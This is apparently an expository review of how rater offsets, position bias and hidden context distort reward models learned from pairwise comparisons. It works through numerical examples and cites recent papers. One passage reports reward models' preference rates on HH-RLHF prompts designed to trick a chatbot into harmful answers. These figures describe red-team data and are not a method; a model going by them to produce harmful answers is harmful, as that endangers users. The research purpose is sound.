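When raters give numerical scores, offsets that average zero across raters disappear from the average score as the number of raters grows. Offsets are harder to average out of choices because the probability of choosing y1 is a nonlinear function of the rater's personal gap. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace the problem to standard training, which treats the average of the raters' choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of a rater with the average gap.

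If the offsets are symmetric around zero, this substitution moves the pooled probability toward 50% but not past it. In the running example, the share of correct labels falls from 84% to 76%. Fitting a Thurstone model that assumes s_e = 1 would then give a gap of 0.71 instead of 1. The effect can be much larger. Under Bradley–Terry with D = 1, if half the raters have an offset of +3 and half have an offset of -3, their personal gaps are 4 and -2, and they choose y1 with probabilities 98% and 12%. The pooled share is 55%, and the fitted gap is only 0.20.

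The average preference keeps its direction because raters with opposite offsets can be paired. If the gap without an offset is D, a rater with offset B has a gap of D + B, and a rater with offset -B has a gap of D - B. When D is positive, the rater with the larger gap favours y1 more strongly than the other can favour y2, so each pair favours y1 on average. The argument holds for any symmetric noise wide enough that both raters sometimes err.

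Skewed offsets have no such matching. Suppose 60% of raters have a personal gap of +2 and 40% have a gap of -4. The mean gap is 0.6 × 2 - 0.4 × 4 = -0.4, so y2 is better on average. In the notation of the model, D is -0.4 and the offsets are +2.4 and -3.6, which average exactly zero. Under Bradley–Terry, the pooled probability of choosing y1 is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.54

A pooled model fitted to unlimited data for this pair scores y1 higher by 0.14. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Widening their gap from -2 to -4 lowers their chance of choosing y1 only from 12% to 2%.

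Noisier raters would remove the reversal. If the noise were ten times as large relative to the gaps, the pooled probability would be 0.49, on the correct side. The curve is almost straight near its centre, so people with strong preferences make visibly fewer errors than people with weak ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a general limit. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and let β set how sharply choices follow utility. They then compare the average utility of the best response with what a method achieves. With one comparison per user and unlimited users, the worst-case ratio for any method is at least

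(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β)) / (1 - exp(-β))

For β = 1 this is 1.08, a small loss. For β = 5 it is 2.53, so in some population even the best method obtains only about 40% of the average utility available.

Whether the reversal is an error depends on what the offsets represent. If 40% of users would suffer badly from y1, their strong preference against it is information that the pooled model loses. But a strong preference may also be a mistake. Suppose y1 is better by 1, 80% of raters have no offset, and 20% misread the task, giving them an offset of -10. The mean gap is -1, but the pooled Bradley–Terry probability still favours y1 at 58%, because the curve is flat at its ends and this limits the effect of the mistaken raters' large offset. Liu, Shi and Sun leave open whether a reward model should aim for average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personalised utility or some robust compromise.

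### Repeated answers from one rater

The reversal complicates the advice to collect only a few labels from each rater. If raters give choices instead of scores, adding more people with one label each makes the 54% more precise but doesn't correct it. Repeated choices from one person show how close that person's choice probability is to 0 or 1, and so how large their personal gap is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many repetitions are needed to rank AI models by average utility.

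Their simplest method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limits each estimate to the range that gaps can take, and averages the results. If someone's true gap is at the top of the range, random errors can lower the estimate but not raise it, so the estimates are biased. This bias shrinks only as 1/√d, where d is the number of repetitions, so d may have to grow like 1/Δ² to resolve an average difference Δ between two models.

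A better estimate uses sums of reciprocals. If a person chooses y1 in W of d comparisons, the estimated gap is H(W) - H(d - W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H(0) = 0. If a parameter β sets how sharply choices follow utility, this estimate is divided by β. On average, the estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true gap, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. The number of repetitions therefore needs to grow only like log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate. Another of their methods randomises the number of repetitions, which keeps the average per person constant while a few people answer many times.

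In the 60/40 example, the average of these estimates with one answer per rater is +0.07, which has the wrong sign. The average stays positive up to 11 answers per rater and becomes negative at 12. Even then it is so close to zero that confirming the sign would take many raters.

Few datasets come close to that. Aiyer and Shao cite 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in Arena's January 2024 data, which is fewer than three votes per user across all questions. Their analysis also assumes that repeated answers are independent. A person who sees the same two responses 12 times will probably remember their earlier answer, and if so, the repetitions add little information.

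### Hidden context and Borda counts

A reward model scores many responses at once, so the error on one pair can spread to others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this using hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others, if comparisons are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs and the model can give any response any score.

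Ranking by Borda count can fail even when offsets are symmetric and every pairwise majority is correct. Consider six responses to one prompt, with s_e = 1. Four weak ones have reward 0, a short good one has reward 1 and a long good one has reward 1.2. Offsets vary between raters only for the long response, with a standard deviation of 1. The short response beats each weak one 84% of the time. The long response beats each weak one only 80% of the time, because the variation in offsets flattens its win rates toward 50%, but it wins 56% of its direct comparisons with the short one. Averaged over its five opponents, the short response wins 76.2% of comparisons and the long response 75.3%. The pooled model therefore scores the short response higher, even though its reward is lower.

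No set of scores could reproduce all these shares. Under Bradley–Terry, the results against the weak responses imply that the short response should beat the long one 57% of the time, but it does so only 44% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit minimises the average divergence between the observed shares and the model's probabilities, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In the example, there are eight types of comparison with a weak response for every one between the two good responses, so comparisons with weak responses have the most influence on the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise notes that a broadly acceptable response can score higher than one with stronger support in a direct comparison.

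Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the pooled fit ranks responses by their average value if the offsets for different responses are independent, average zero and have the same distribution. This holds even if that distribution is skewed, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. But a persistent weight on length violates these assumptions. It makes offsets larger for long responses than for short ones, and it links the offsets of any two long responses.

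Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the information benefit greatly, so including it has the higher average value, but a pooled model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when each rater chooses without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile among each rater's valuations, which doesn't reflect how much more a rater values their favourite response than the others.

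Shirali and colleagues give a similar example about summary length. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while the medium summary averages 1. Yet under Bradley–Terry the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so the pooled model ranks it first even with unlimited data.

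The ranking can also depend on how often developers sample each response. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about y1 and y2, whose average rewards are 4.5 and 5. The pooled model correctly ranks y2 higher when a third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but it ranks y1 higher when that share rises to 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

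Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a real case of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 68.2%, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. Two sets of instructions probably divide labels more sharply than personal taste does, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but may overstate its usual size.

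Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a spread as well as a mean for each response. One version models the probability of choosing y1 as

Φ([μ(y1) - μ(y2)] / √[σ(y1)² + σ(y2)²])

This is the accuracy formula from the running example, with the spreads estimated from the data. It can represent a long response that is good on average but that raters disagree about. However, the model does not use rater identities, so σ combines persistent disagreement with random noise.

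### The extra loss of a single model

*MiCRo* measures the cost of pooling by the quality of predictions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that raters belong to K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards, and that every group supplies at least a share ρ of the labels for each prompt. They compare a single model with a predictor that knows which group each rater belongs to. Even that predictor has some loss, H, because labels are noisy. Their theorem states that the single model's loss is at least

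H + 2ρK × V

where V is the variance between the groups' average choice probabilities, itself averaged over prompts. More data or a larger network cannot remove the second term.

In the 60/40 example with one pair, K is 2 and ρ is 0.4. The groups choose y1 with probabilities 0.881 and 0.018, so V is 0.186 and the extra loss is at least 0.30. Calculating the extra loss directly gives 0.44. For comparison, guessing 50% on every label would give a total loss of 0.69.

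The theorem is less informative when there are many pairs, because V averages each group's probabilities over pairs before comparing the groups. If both responses come independently from the same language model and their order is arbitrary, every group chooses the first response half the time on average, so V is zero even if the groups disagree completely. An earlier step in Shen and colleagues' proof compares the groups pair by pair, so their conclusion that pooling has a downside still holds whenever groups differ on individual pairs.

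A model can also have a higher loss and still rank the responses correctly. In the symmetric example with personal gaps of 4 and -2, a single model predicts individual raters poorly but still ranks the better response higher. The theorem is about how well a model predicts raters' choices, while the 60/40 example and the Borda results are about which response it ranks higher.

Shen and colleagues' experiments test differences between criteria, not between people. On RPR, a dataset with labels for nine criteria such as humour and factual accuracy, a single reward model averaged 66% accuracy. It scored 88% on humour but only 42% on factual accuracy and 33% on scientific rigour, both worse than guessing. Their method, which learns several reward functions and uses 50 labelled pairs per criterion to choose between them, averaged 82%. On HelpSteer2, whose criteria include helpfulness and correctness,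 accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%. They also removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, so the criteria conflict more than they would in the full data.

### Why test labels from the same raters hide the error

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. If the same people labelled both sets, their persistent offsets appear in both. In the earlier example, ten raters each score one pair 100 times. Their average is close to D plus the mean of their ten offsets, and any further scores from them will centre on the same value. The standard error estimated from noise alone is 0.03, while the actual standard error is 0.32. Testing on new pairs does not solve the problem if the offsets come from a weight on length, because the raters apply the same weights to the new pairs.

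Developers who select models by test accuracy can even end up choosing the worse model. With the shared bias of -1.5, raters choose the better response 36% of the time. A reward model that has learned the bias and always prefers the worse response on such pairs would agree with 64% of the test labels, while a model that always chose correctly would agree with 36%.

Labels from new raters, like those in InstructGPT's test on held-out labelers, reveal only the part of the error specific to the original raters. In the 60/40 example, new raters from the same population would again choose y1 54% of the time. A pooled model that prefers y1 would therefore pass the test, even though y2 is better on average.

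## Raters who favour the first or the second position

A position offset does not cancel out in a comparison, but it depends on where a response appears on the screen, so the people who run an annotation project can control which response it helps by setting the display order.

Suppose developers compare a new system with an old one and always put the new system's response first. The new response is worse by 1 (D = -1), the noise has s_e = 1, and every rater leans towards the first position with k = 2. A rater then picks the worse response with probability Φ(-1 + 2) = 84%. As with any shared bias, collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A Thurstone model without a position term would estimate the gap as D + k = +1. A reward model doesn't take display order as an input either, so training would raise its scores for features typical of the new system's writing,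 such as its formatting.

### What random order repairs, and what it costs

Shuffling the order makes the offset favour each response half the time. If one response is better by D = 1, with the same noise and k = 2, a rater picks it with probability Φ(3) = 99.9% when it comes first and Φ(-1) = 15.9% when it comes second. The average is 58%, compared with 84% for a rater with no offset.

This average stays above 50% however large k becomes, because random order makes the offset symmetric around zero. This holds even if every rater leans towards the same position. Randomising the order therefore corrects for a shared lean, which hiring more raters cannot do.

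The shuffled labels carry less information. A Thurstone fit to them gives a gap of 0.20 instead of 1. A majority vote needs about 39 of these labels to be as accurate as one label from a rater with no offset.

Asking the same rater in both orders makes better use of the labels. If the rater has forgotten their first answer, they will pick the same position twice in 84% of cases, which gives no information about the responses. In the other 16% they pick the same response twice, and that response is the better one 99% of the time. So one usable verdict takes about a dozen labels. In a real dataset, the pairs that yield a verdict would also tend to have large gaps between the responses, because a large gap overcomes the offset more often.

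In *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that act as judges, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that under the Bradley–Terry model the averaged probability always lies closer to 50% than the probability without the offset, but on the same side. The averaged probabilities also no longer fit a single set of scores. Suppose y1 leads y2 by 1 and y2 leads y3 by 1, with k = 2. The averaged probabilities then imply a lead of 0.45 for each pair, so y1 should lead y3 by 0.90, but the averaged probability for y1 and y3 implies a lead of 1.05. The discrepancy is modest, and Cai and colleagues note that averaging can act roughly like a change of scale. For k = 2, it shrinks small leads to about 42% of their size.

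Averaging the log-odds, log(p/(1-p)), over the two orders avoids the shrinkage. The log-odds equal D + k when the better response comes first and D - k when it comes second, so their mean is D and half their difference is k. A single label has no log-odds, so in practice this means fitting a model with a term for the order.

Position can decide many of a language-model judge's choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models chose between two texts and saw each pair in both orders. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and in the median run position decided 40% of the items. One model's share was 11% in one run and 49% in another on the same day, with the same comparison, so a judge's position offset can be less persistent than the additive model requires.

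### When comparisons reveal the offset

If the order varies in the right way, the offset can be estimated and removed. Cai and colleagues give the exact condition. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers item i to item j are

s_i - s_j + a·b

where s_i is the judge's score for item i, a is +1 if i comes first and -1 if it comes second, and b is the position offset k_u under another symbol.

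Suppose one rater compares A with B, B with C, and C with A many times, and the first-named item always comes first. The log-odds for the three pairs add up to

(r(A) - r(B) + k) + (r(B) - r(C) + k) + (r(C) - r(A) + k) = 3k

The reward gaps sum to zero because the comparisons return to their starting point, so the three log-odds sum to 3k. If the rater picks the first-named item in 82%, 82% and 18% of cases, the log-odds are 1.5, 1.5 and -1.5. They sum to 1.5, so k is 0.5. Subtracting k from each log-odds value leaves reward gaps of 1, 1 and -2, which are consistent with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

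Without the third comparison, the data form a chain and cannot be used to estimate k. Log-odds of 1.5 for A over B and for B over C fit three explanations equally well: k = 0 with gaps of 1.5, k = 1.5 with three equally good items, and k = 3 with C as the best item. Repeating the same comparisons any number of times would not distinguish these explanations.

The general rule requires the comparisons to connect all the items and to include at least one cycle that makes the offset identifiable. Each comparison in a cycle is a step from one item to the next, and the number of steps that leave the item shown first must differ from the number that leave the item shown second. The shortest such cycle is one pair shown in both orders, where the counts are 2 and 0. But if every comparison shows a new system's response first and an old system's response second, the two kinds of step alternate, so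 the counts are equal in every cycle. The offset is then indistinguishable from a uniform advantage for the new system.

Each rater's own comparisons must contain a suitable cycle, which is rare when most responses appear in only one comparison. A reward model partly avoids this requirement because it relies on shared features. In a related result, Cai and colleagues prove that if judges' scores vary along only a few known directions, a judge needs enough comparisons to determine one quantity per direction and the offset, rather than a separate score for every item. The display order must still vary independently of the features. If the first response is always 100 words longer than the second, a preference for longer responses and a bias towards the first position predict the same choices.

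Random order also offers a simpler check that needs no cycles. When chance decides which response comes first, that response is as likely to be the better one as the worse one, so a rater with no offset picks it half the time in the long run. A different share points to an offset, but it does not give the offset's size directly. With s_e = 1, a rater with k = 1 picks the first response 84% of the time when the responses are equally good, and only 51% of the time when one is better by 3. (Neither check finds item-specific offsets, which travel with the response when the order changes.)

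Cai and colleagues tested their method on more than 410,000 judgements from 21 language models. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped only 5% of pairs, so the display order was almost entirely one-sided. A pooled fit that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while the fit with an offset for each judge stayed stable. Their model has no order term for the human comparisons, although the mathematics would be the same.

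### Position offsets in crowdsourced rankings

Work on human position offsets goes back further. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, estimated an offset for each annotator together with personal preferences. They built on HodgeRank, which gives each item one score by least squares and treats whatever the scores cannot explain as cycles, or circular preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles to personal rankings, position offsets and noise. Their model is

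y_ij^u = (θ_i + δ_i^u) - (θ_j + δ_j^u) + γ^u + ε_ij^u

Here y is +1 if annotator u prefers i, the item on the left, and -1 otherwise. The common score θ_i replaces the true reward, δ_i^u is the annotator's personal deviation for item i, γ^u is the position offset, and ε is zero-mean random noise. This is the additive model with b_u and k_u in different symbols, except that θ is a consensus score, so it includes any bias the annotators share.

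The model has far too many free parameters because it gives each annotator a separate deviation for every item. Xu and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that most annotators follow the common scores and have no position offset, so nearly all the δ and γ terms are exactly zero. Their penalty adds up the absolute values of the offsets and the lengths of the annotators' deviation vectors. This gives each annotator either no personal ranking or one that covers every item.

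The fitting procedure starts from the consensus and lets annotators depart from it one at a time:

1. Fit the common scores by least squares, with all offsets and deviations set to zero. Give each of these terms a running total, also starting at zero.
2. Refit the common scores to whatever the current offsets and deviations leave unexplained.
3. Add to each running total a small multiple of the error that its term could reduce. For a position offset, this is the sum of the annotator's prediction errors, so the total grows if the annotator keeps clicking left more often than the scores predict.
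4. Leave a term at zero while its running total is below 1 in size. Once the total passes 1, set the term in proportion to the excess.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the procedure runs long enough, every annotator gets their own terms and the model overfits. Xu and colleagues use cross-validation to decide when to stop. They split the training data into parts, fit the path with each part left out in turn, and choose the point where predictions for the left-out part are best on average.

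They applied the method to three sets of human comparisons. In one, 94 volunteers made 14,011 judgements of which of two faces was older. In another, 342 observers compared distorted versions of photographs 52,043 times, and the reported results are for one of the 15 original photographs. In the third, 340 people made 8,823 choices between colleges. The table lists the left and right clicks of the ten annotators in each dataset whose position offsets became nonzero earliest.

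| Order of entry | Face ages (left / right) | Image quality (left / right) | Colleges (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 270 | 96 / 0 | 148 / 0 |
| 2 | 191 / 9 | 90 / 0 | 127 / 0 |
| 3 | 213 / 66 | 77 / 0 | 189 / 67 |
| 4 | 110 / 15 | 74 / 4 | 253 / 324 |
| 5 | 79 / 1 | 58 / 0 | 11 / 62 |
| 6 | 79 / 5 | 55 / 0 | 20 / 70 |
| 7 | 63 / 0 | 49 / 2 | 45 / 0 |
| 8 | 60 / 3 | 42 / 0 | 16 / 54 |
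| 9 | 74 / 25 | 46 / 2 | 35 / 0 |
| 10 | 40 / 0 | 34 / 0 | 34 / 0 |

Annotators enter almost exactly in order of the difference between their left and right click counts, as step 3 would suggest. The order therefore reflects the amount of evidence as well as how strongly each annotator favours one side. In the college data, the fourth annotator clicked left 253 times and right 324 times, which is only 56% right, but enters before someone who clicked left 45 times out of 45. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the fourth annotator's about three times in 1,000, so one such case among 340 people would not be surprising.

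Adding the annotator terms reduced the average error on held-out comparisons from 0.57 to 0.45 for face ages, from 0.51 to 0.32 for image quality and from 0.82 to 0.72 for colleges. These appear to be squared errors, on a scale where always predicting 0 would score 1. The model added personal rankings at the same time as the position offsets, so the improvement can't be attributed to the offsets alone. Part of the gain also comes from predicting the repeated choices of raters who always click left, so a lower error doesn't prove that the common ranking became more accurate.

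### The default button

The follow-up paper *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) replaced the linear model with Bradley–Terry and Thurstone versions, which suit two-way choices better. On the image-quality data, HodgeRank predicted the wrong winner in 19% of held-out comparisons, the linear model with annotator terms in 11%, and the Bradley–Terry version in 7%. On the college data, the error rates were 31%, 27% and 26%.

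The linear model also gave spurious personal rankings to annotators who clicked only one side. If someone always clicks left, y is +1 for every pair, and a linear model can match this only with an offset of 1 and a personal ranking that exactly cancels the common one. In the image data, nine of the ten annotators with the most distinctive personal rankings clicked one side almost every time. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't need a personal ranking to fit someone who always clicks left, because a large offset alone makes the probability of a left click nearly 1.

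Both papers trace the left clicks to the interface. In the image-quality list, every annotator who clicked only one side clicked left. Xu and colleagues checked the platform and found that it selected the left button by default, so lazy annotators could submit answers without choosing. These offsets depended on both the annotator and the interface, and a form with no default might have removed most of them. The same people might then have clicked at random, which would make their labels noisy instead of biased.

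### Deciding whom to flag

The path ranks annotators by how strongly they are suspected of bias, but it doesn't set a cutoff for flagging them. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler model, with position offsets but no personal rankings. It limits the expected share of flagged annotators who are wrongly flagged to a chosen level, such as 10%.

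For each annotator, the method constructs a decoy, an artificial variable with the same correlations as the real one but no effect on the choices. It then runs the fitting path with the real variables and the decoys together. An annotator with no position offset is equally likely to enter before or after their decoy, so the number of decoys that enter first estimates how many such annotators have entered before theirs. The method flags annotators who enter early and before their decoys, and sets the cut-off so that the number of decoys entering first is at most 10% of the number of annotators flagged.

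In simulations with 50 biased annotators among 150, the method found between 48 and 50 of them on average, and 10% to 13% of those it flagged were unbiased. In the real data, it flagged 17 of the 94 annotators who judged ages and 36 of the 340 who compared colleges, but only 6 of the 346 who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Correcting for the flagged annotators in the age data changed the order of some closely matched faces, and the new order was closer to the people's real ages.

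A simple limit on the ratio of left to right clicks would have flagged different people. In the reading data, two annotators each clicked left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs, so the better answer was mostly on the left. The other agreed on only three, and the method flagged only this second annotator. The 10% limit applies to a list as a whole, not to each name on it. The college list includes someone who made only one comparison, which is little evidence of a habit.

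### Answers that ignore the responses

An additive offset assumes that the rater always weighs the responses, so a large enough gap overcomes the lean. A tired annotator may instead judge most pairs properly and click left on the rest without reading them. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, model this second habit. Their model, factorBT, gives the probability that worker u prefers i to j as

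λ_u σ(s_i - s_j) + (1 - λ_u) σ(x · h_u)

where σ is the logistic function. The worker judges on merit with probability λ_u. Otherwise the answer depends on x, a list of irrelevant features of the display, and on h_u, the worker's reaction to each of them. For position, x is +1 if i is on the left and -1 if it is on the right.

The two models differ most on easy pairs. With an additive offset of 2, noise of 1 and random order, a rater chooses the better response more than 99% of the time when the quality gap is 5. A worker who clicks left without looking on 30% of pairs gets half of those wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 85% however large the gap is.

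Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 comparisons of reading difficulty, adding simulated workers who always chose the left passage. Only factorBT kept its accuracy as the number of simulated workers rose to equal the number of real ones. It was also the most accurate method before they added the simulated workers, which they take as a sign that the original data contained position bias.

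Bugakova and colleagues also asked workers which of two pages of search results was more relevant, having arranged for one page to be better. When they added workers who always clicked left, factorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model both kept the better search engine ahead, while the other methods were unstable. In a second test, half of the added workers always clicked left and half always chose the page from Yandex, the company that ran the study. CrowdBT, an older method that gives each worker a single accuracy and has no bias terms, was then more stable than factorBT. The researchers leave this result for further study. It probably arose partly because Yandex had the better page in that test, so workers who always chose it were always right and CrowdBT could assign them high accuracy.

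Their objection that the earlier work by Xu and colleagues discards every label from a flagged annotator, including honest ones, is only partly fair. The false-discovery paper describes removing these annotators, but its final equation keeps their labels and gives each annotator a position offset.

### How strong the lean is in language-model data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used Nvidia dataset of comparisons between language-model responses. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. The second response won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The remaining tasks showed no preference on average.

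Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written the second response more often, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. The annotators had also scored each response separately before choosing, and the second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This difference is similar to the one in their choices, as expected if the second responses were slightly better, but reading order could have influenced the scores too. Showing some pairs in both orders would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

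Among tasks with a winner, the second response won 53%, which corresponds to an offset of about -0.13 under Bradley–Terry if the responses were otherwise equal. Even if position caused the whole difference, an offset of that size would lower average accuracy only slightly under random order, by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a pair with a gap of 1.

Wang and colleagues contrast their figure with position biases of 25% to 75% for language-model judges in 2023. Newer judges still show position bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language-model judges, the judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the response people preferred was second almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response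 more than 60% of the time. However, if the researchers shuffled the responses after people had judged them, the human figure would be about 50% regardless of any position bias in the raters.

Recent measurements on people come from related tasks. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, reports how often human annotators chose each position, but the correct answer was usually second, so the shares partly reflect good judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which people judged debates with the speaking order balanced. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Averaging the log-odds, as in Cai and colleagues' formula, gives a gap of 0.08 in favour of the correct side and a position offset of 0.45 towards the first speaker, so speaking order affected the verdicts more than which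 side was correct. Some of that effect may be a real advantage of opening a debate, which has no obvious counterpart when someone reads two finished responses.

All these figures are averages over many people, so strong individual offsets in opposite directions can cancel out. In the face-age data, the annotator whose offset appeared first clicked right 75% of the time, while the next nine all favoured the left.

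## What comparisons can and cannot identify about bias

Swapping the order of the responses can reveal a position offset, but it cannot separate an item-specific offset from quality. How much comparisons reveal about an item-specific offset depends on how many labels each rater gives, whether the dataset records which rater gave each label, and to what extent other raters share the offset.

### One label from each rater

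When every label comes from a different rater, the share who prefer y1 depends only on D / √(s_b² + s_e²). For the earlier pair with D = 1, s_e = 1 and s_b = 1, that share is 76%. Raters with no offsets would produce the same share if their noise had a standard deviation of 1.41, or if their noise stayed at 1 and the reward gap were only 0.71. More labels of this kind make the 76% more precise but cannot distinguish normally distributed offsets from extra noise or a smaller reward gap.

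A second answer from each rater to the same comparison would help distinguish offsets from noise. If raters forgot their first answers, those with offsets would repeat their choice 75% of the time, while those whose spread was all noise would do so only 64% of the time. But someone has to record which labels came from the same rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the label. Without rater identifiers, a developer cannot group the labels by rater, even if one person gave 500 of them.

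Data from many pairs can at least show where the combined spread is large. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits a mean and a spread for each response, and proves that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor changes no preference probability. It therefore adds information about whether individual responses exceed two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time. If the variation is normal, the response's mean must be 3 and its spread 1. This determines the scale, but the spread still combines noise with persistent disagreement, as it does in distributional preference learning.

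Allowing other distributions does not remove this ambiguity. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) leave the shape of the noise unspecified and can still recover scores up to shift and scale, if some continuous influence on the outcome varies over a wide enough range across comparisons. Its variation shows how strong the influence must be to reverse a choice. In their counterexample, the influence always has a size between 2 and 5, in either direction, while the noise never exceeds 1. The influence then decides every comparison, so any score gap between 0 and 1 fits the data. Even with a suitable influence, one label per rater reveals only the distribution of the sum of offset and noise.

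Pairwise choices also cannot identify the mix of annotator types, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which reports that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Complete rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second in the first case. Rankings help because they link several choices to one person, and rater identifiers can do the same for separate comparisons.

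### Many labels from each rater

Apart from a constant offset, response y is worth v_u(y) = r(y) + b_u(y) to rater u. With rater identifiers and enough labels, we can estimate each rater's choice probabilities, which determine v_u up to a shift and a scale. The scale is undetermined because doubling a rater's valuations and noise together changes none of their choices.

Comparing two raters requires a common scale, which analysts usually get by assuming that all raters are equally noisy. That assumption can be far from true. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that the steepness of people's responses to a difference varied sixfold in a dataset of perceptual comparisons. A steadier rater seems to put more weight on every feature, by the same factor. Steadiness therefore cannot explain a weight on length that is large relative to the rater's other weights.

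On a common scale, subtracting one rater's valuations from another's gives

v_1(y) - v_2(y) = b_1(y) - b_2(y)

up to a constant. The true reward has dropped out, so the data identify how the two raters' offsets differ.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for a single attribute, such as Markdown formatting. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Annotator k adds an amount θ_k to every response that has the attribute. If two annotators judge the same pair and only one response has the attribute, both face the same reward gap, so any difference in their log-odds comes from their values of θ. If the estimated reward gap rises by c in favour of the response with the attribute, both values of θ must fall by c to keep the log-odds the same. The θ of a third annotator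 who shares another such pair with either of them must also fall by c. If chains of shared pairs connect all the annotators, the labels determine every difference between their values of θ but not the average.

As a check, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards two attributes. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for one attribute and 0.98 for the other. Adding the same constant to every estimate would not change a correlation, so the test checks only the part of the biases that the labels can determine.

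The chains require raters to have pairs in common, so they don't work for datasets with one label per pair. A reward model with a limited set of features can partly avoid this requirement. If each rater's comparisons vary enough in length and the other features, developers can estimate the raters' weights and compare them, even between raters who never saw the same pair.

### The shift that no comparison detects

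The undetermined average is a case of a more general problem. Take any function f(y) of the response, add it to the true reward and subtract it from every rater's offset:

[r(y) + f(y)] + [b_u(y) - f(y)] = r(y) + b_u(y)

Comparisons alone cannot distinguish shared bias from reward. Adding a function f to the reward and subtracting it from every rater's offset leaves all valuations and choice probabilities unchanged, so collecting more raters, more labels or both display orders makes no difference. If f is the shared bias, the new reward includes all of it and the new offsets average zero.

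Suppose three raters give extra length weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 per 100 words, and their comparisons are plentiful enough to reveal these weights exactly. Two accounts of the true reward fit equally well:

| | Length has no value | Length is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on length in the true reward | 0 | 0.5 |
| Offset of the first rater | 0.2 | -0.3 |
| Offset of the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
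| Offset of the third rater | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Shared bias | 0.5 | 0 |

Now let y1 be 200 words longer than y2, while y2 is better by 0.6 on everything except length. The raters' personal gaps are -0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so under Bradley–Terry they choose y1 45%, 60% and 73% of the time. The labels are the same whether or not length has value. If it has none, y2 is better by 0.6 and two of the three raters usually choose wrongly. If it is worth 0.5 per 100 words, y1 is better by 0.4 and those two raters are usually right.

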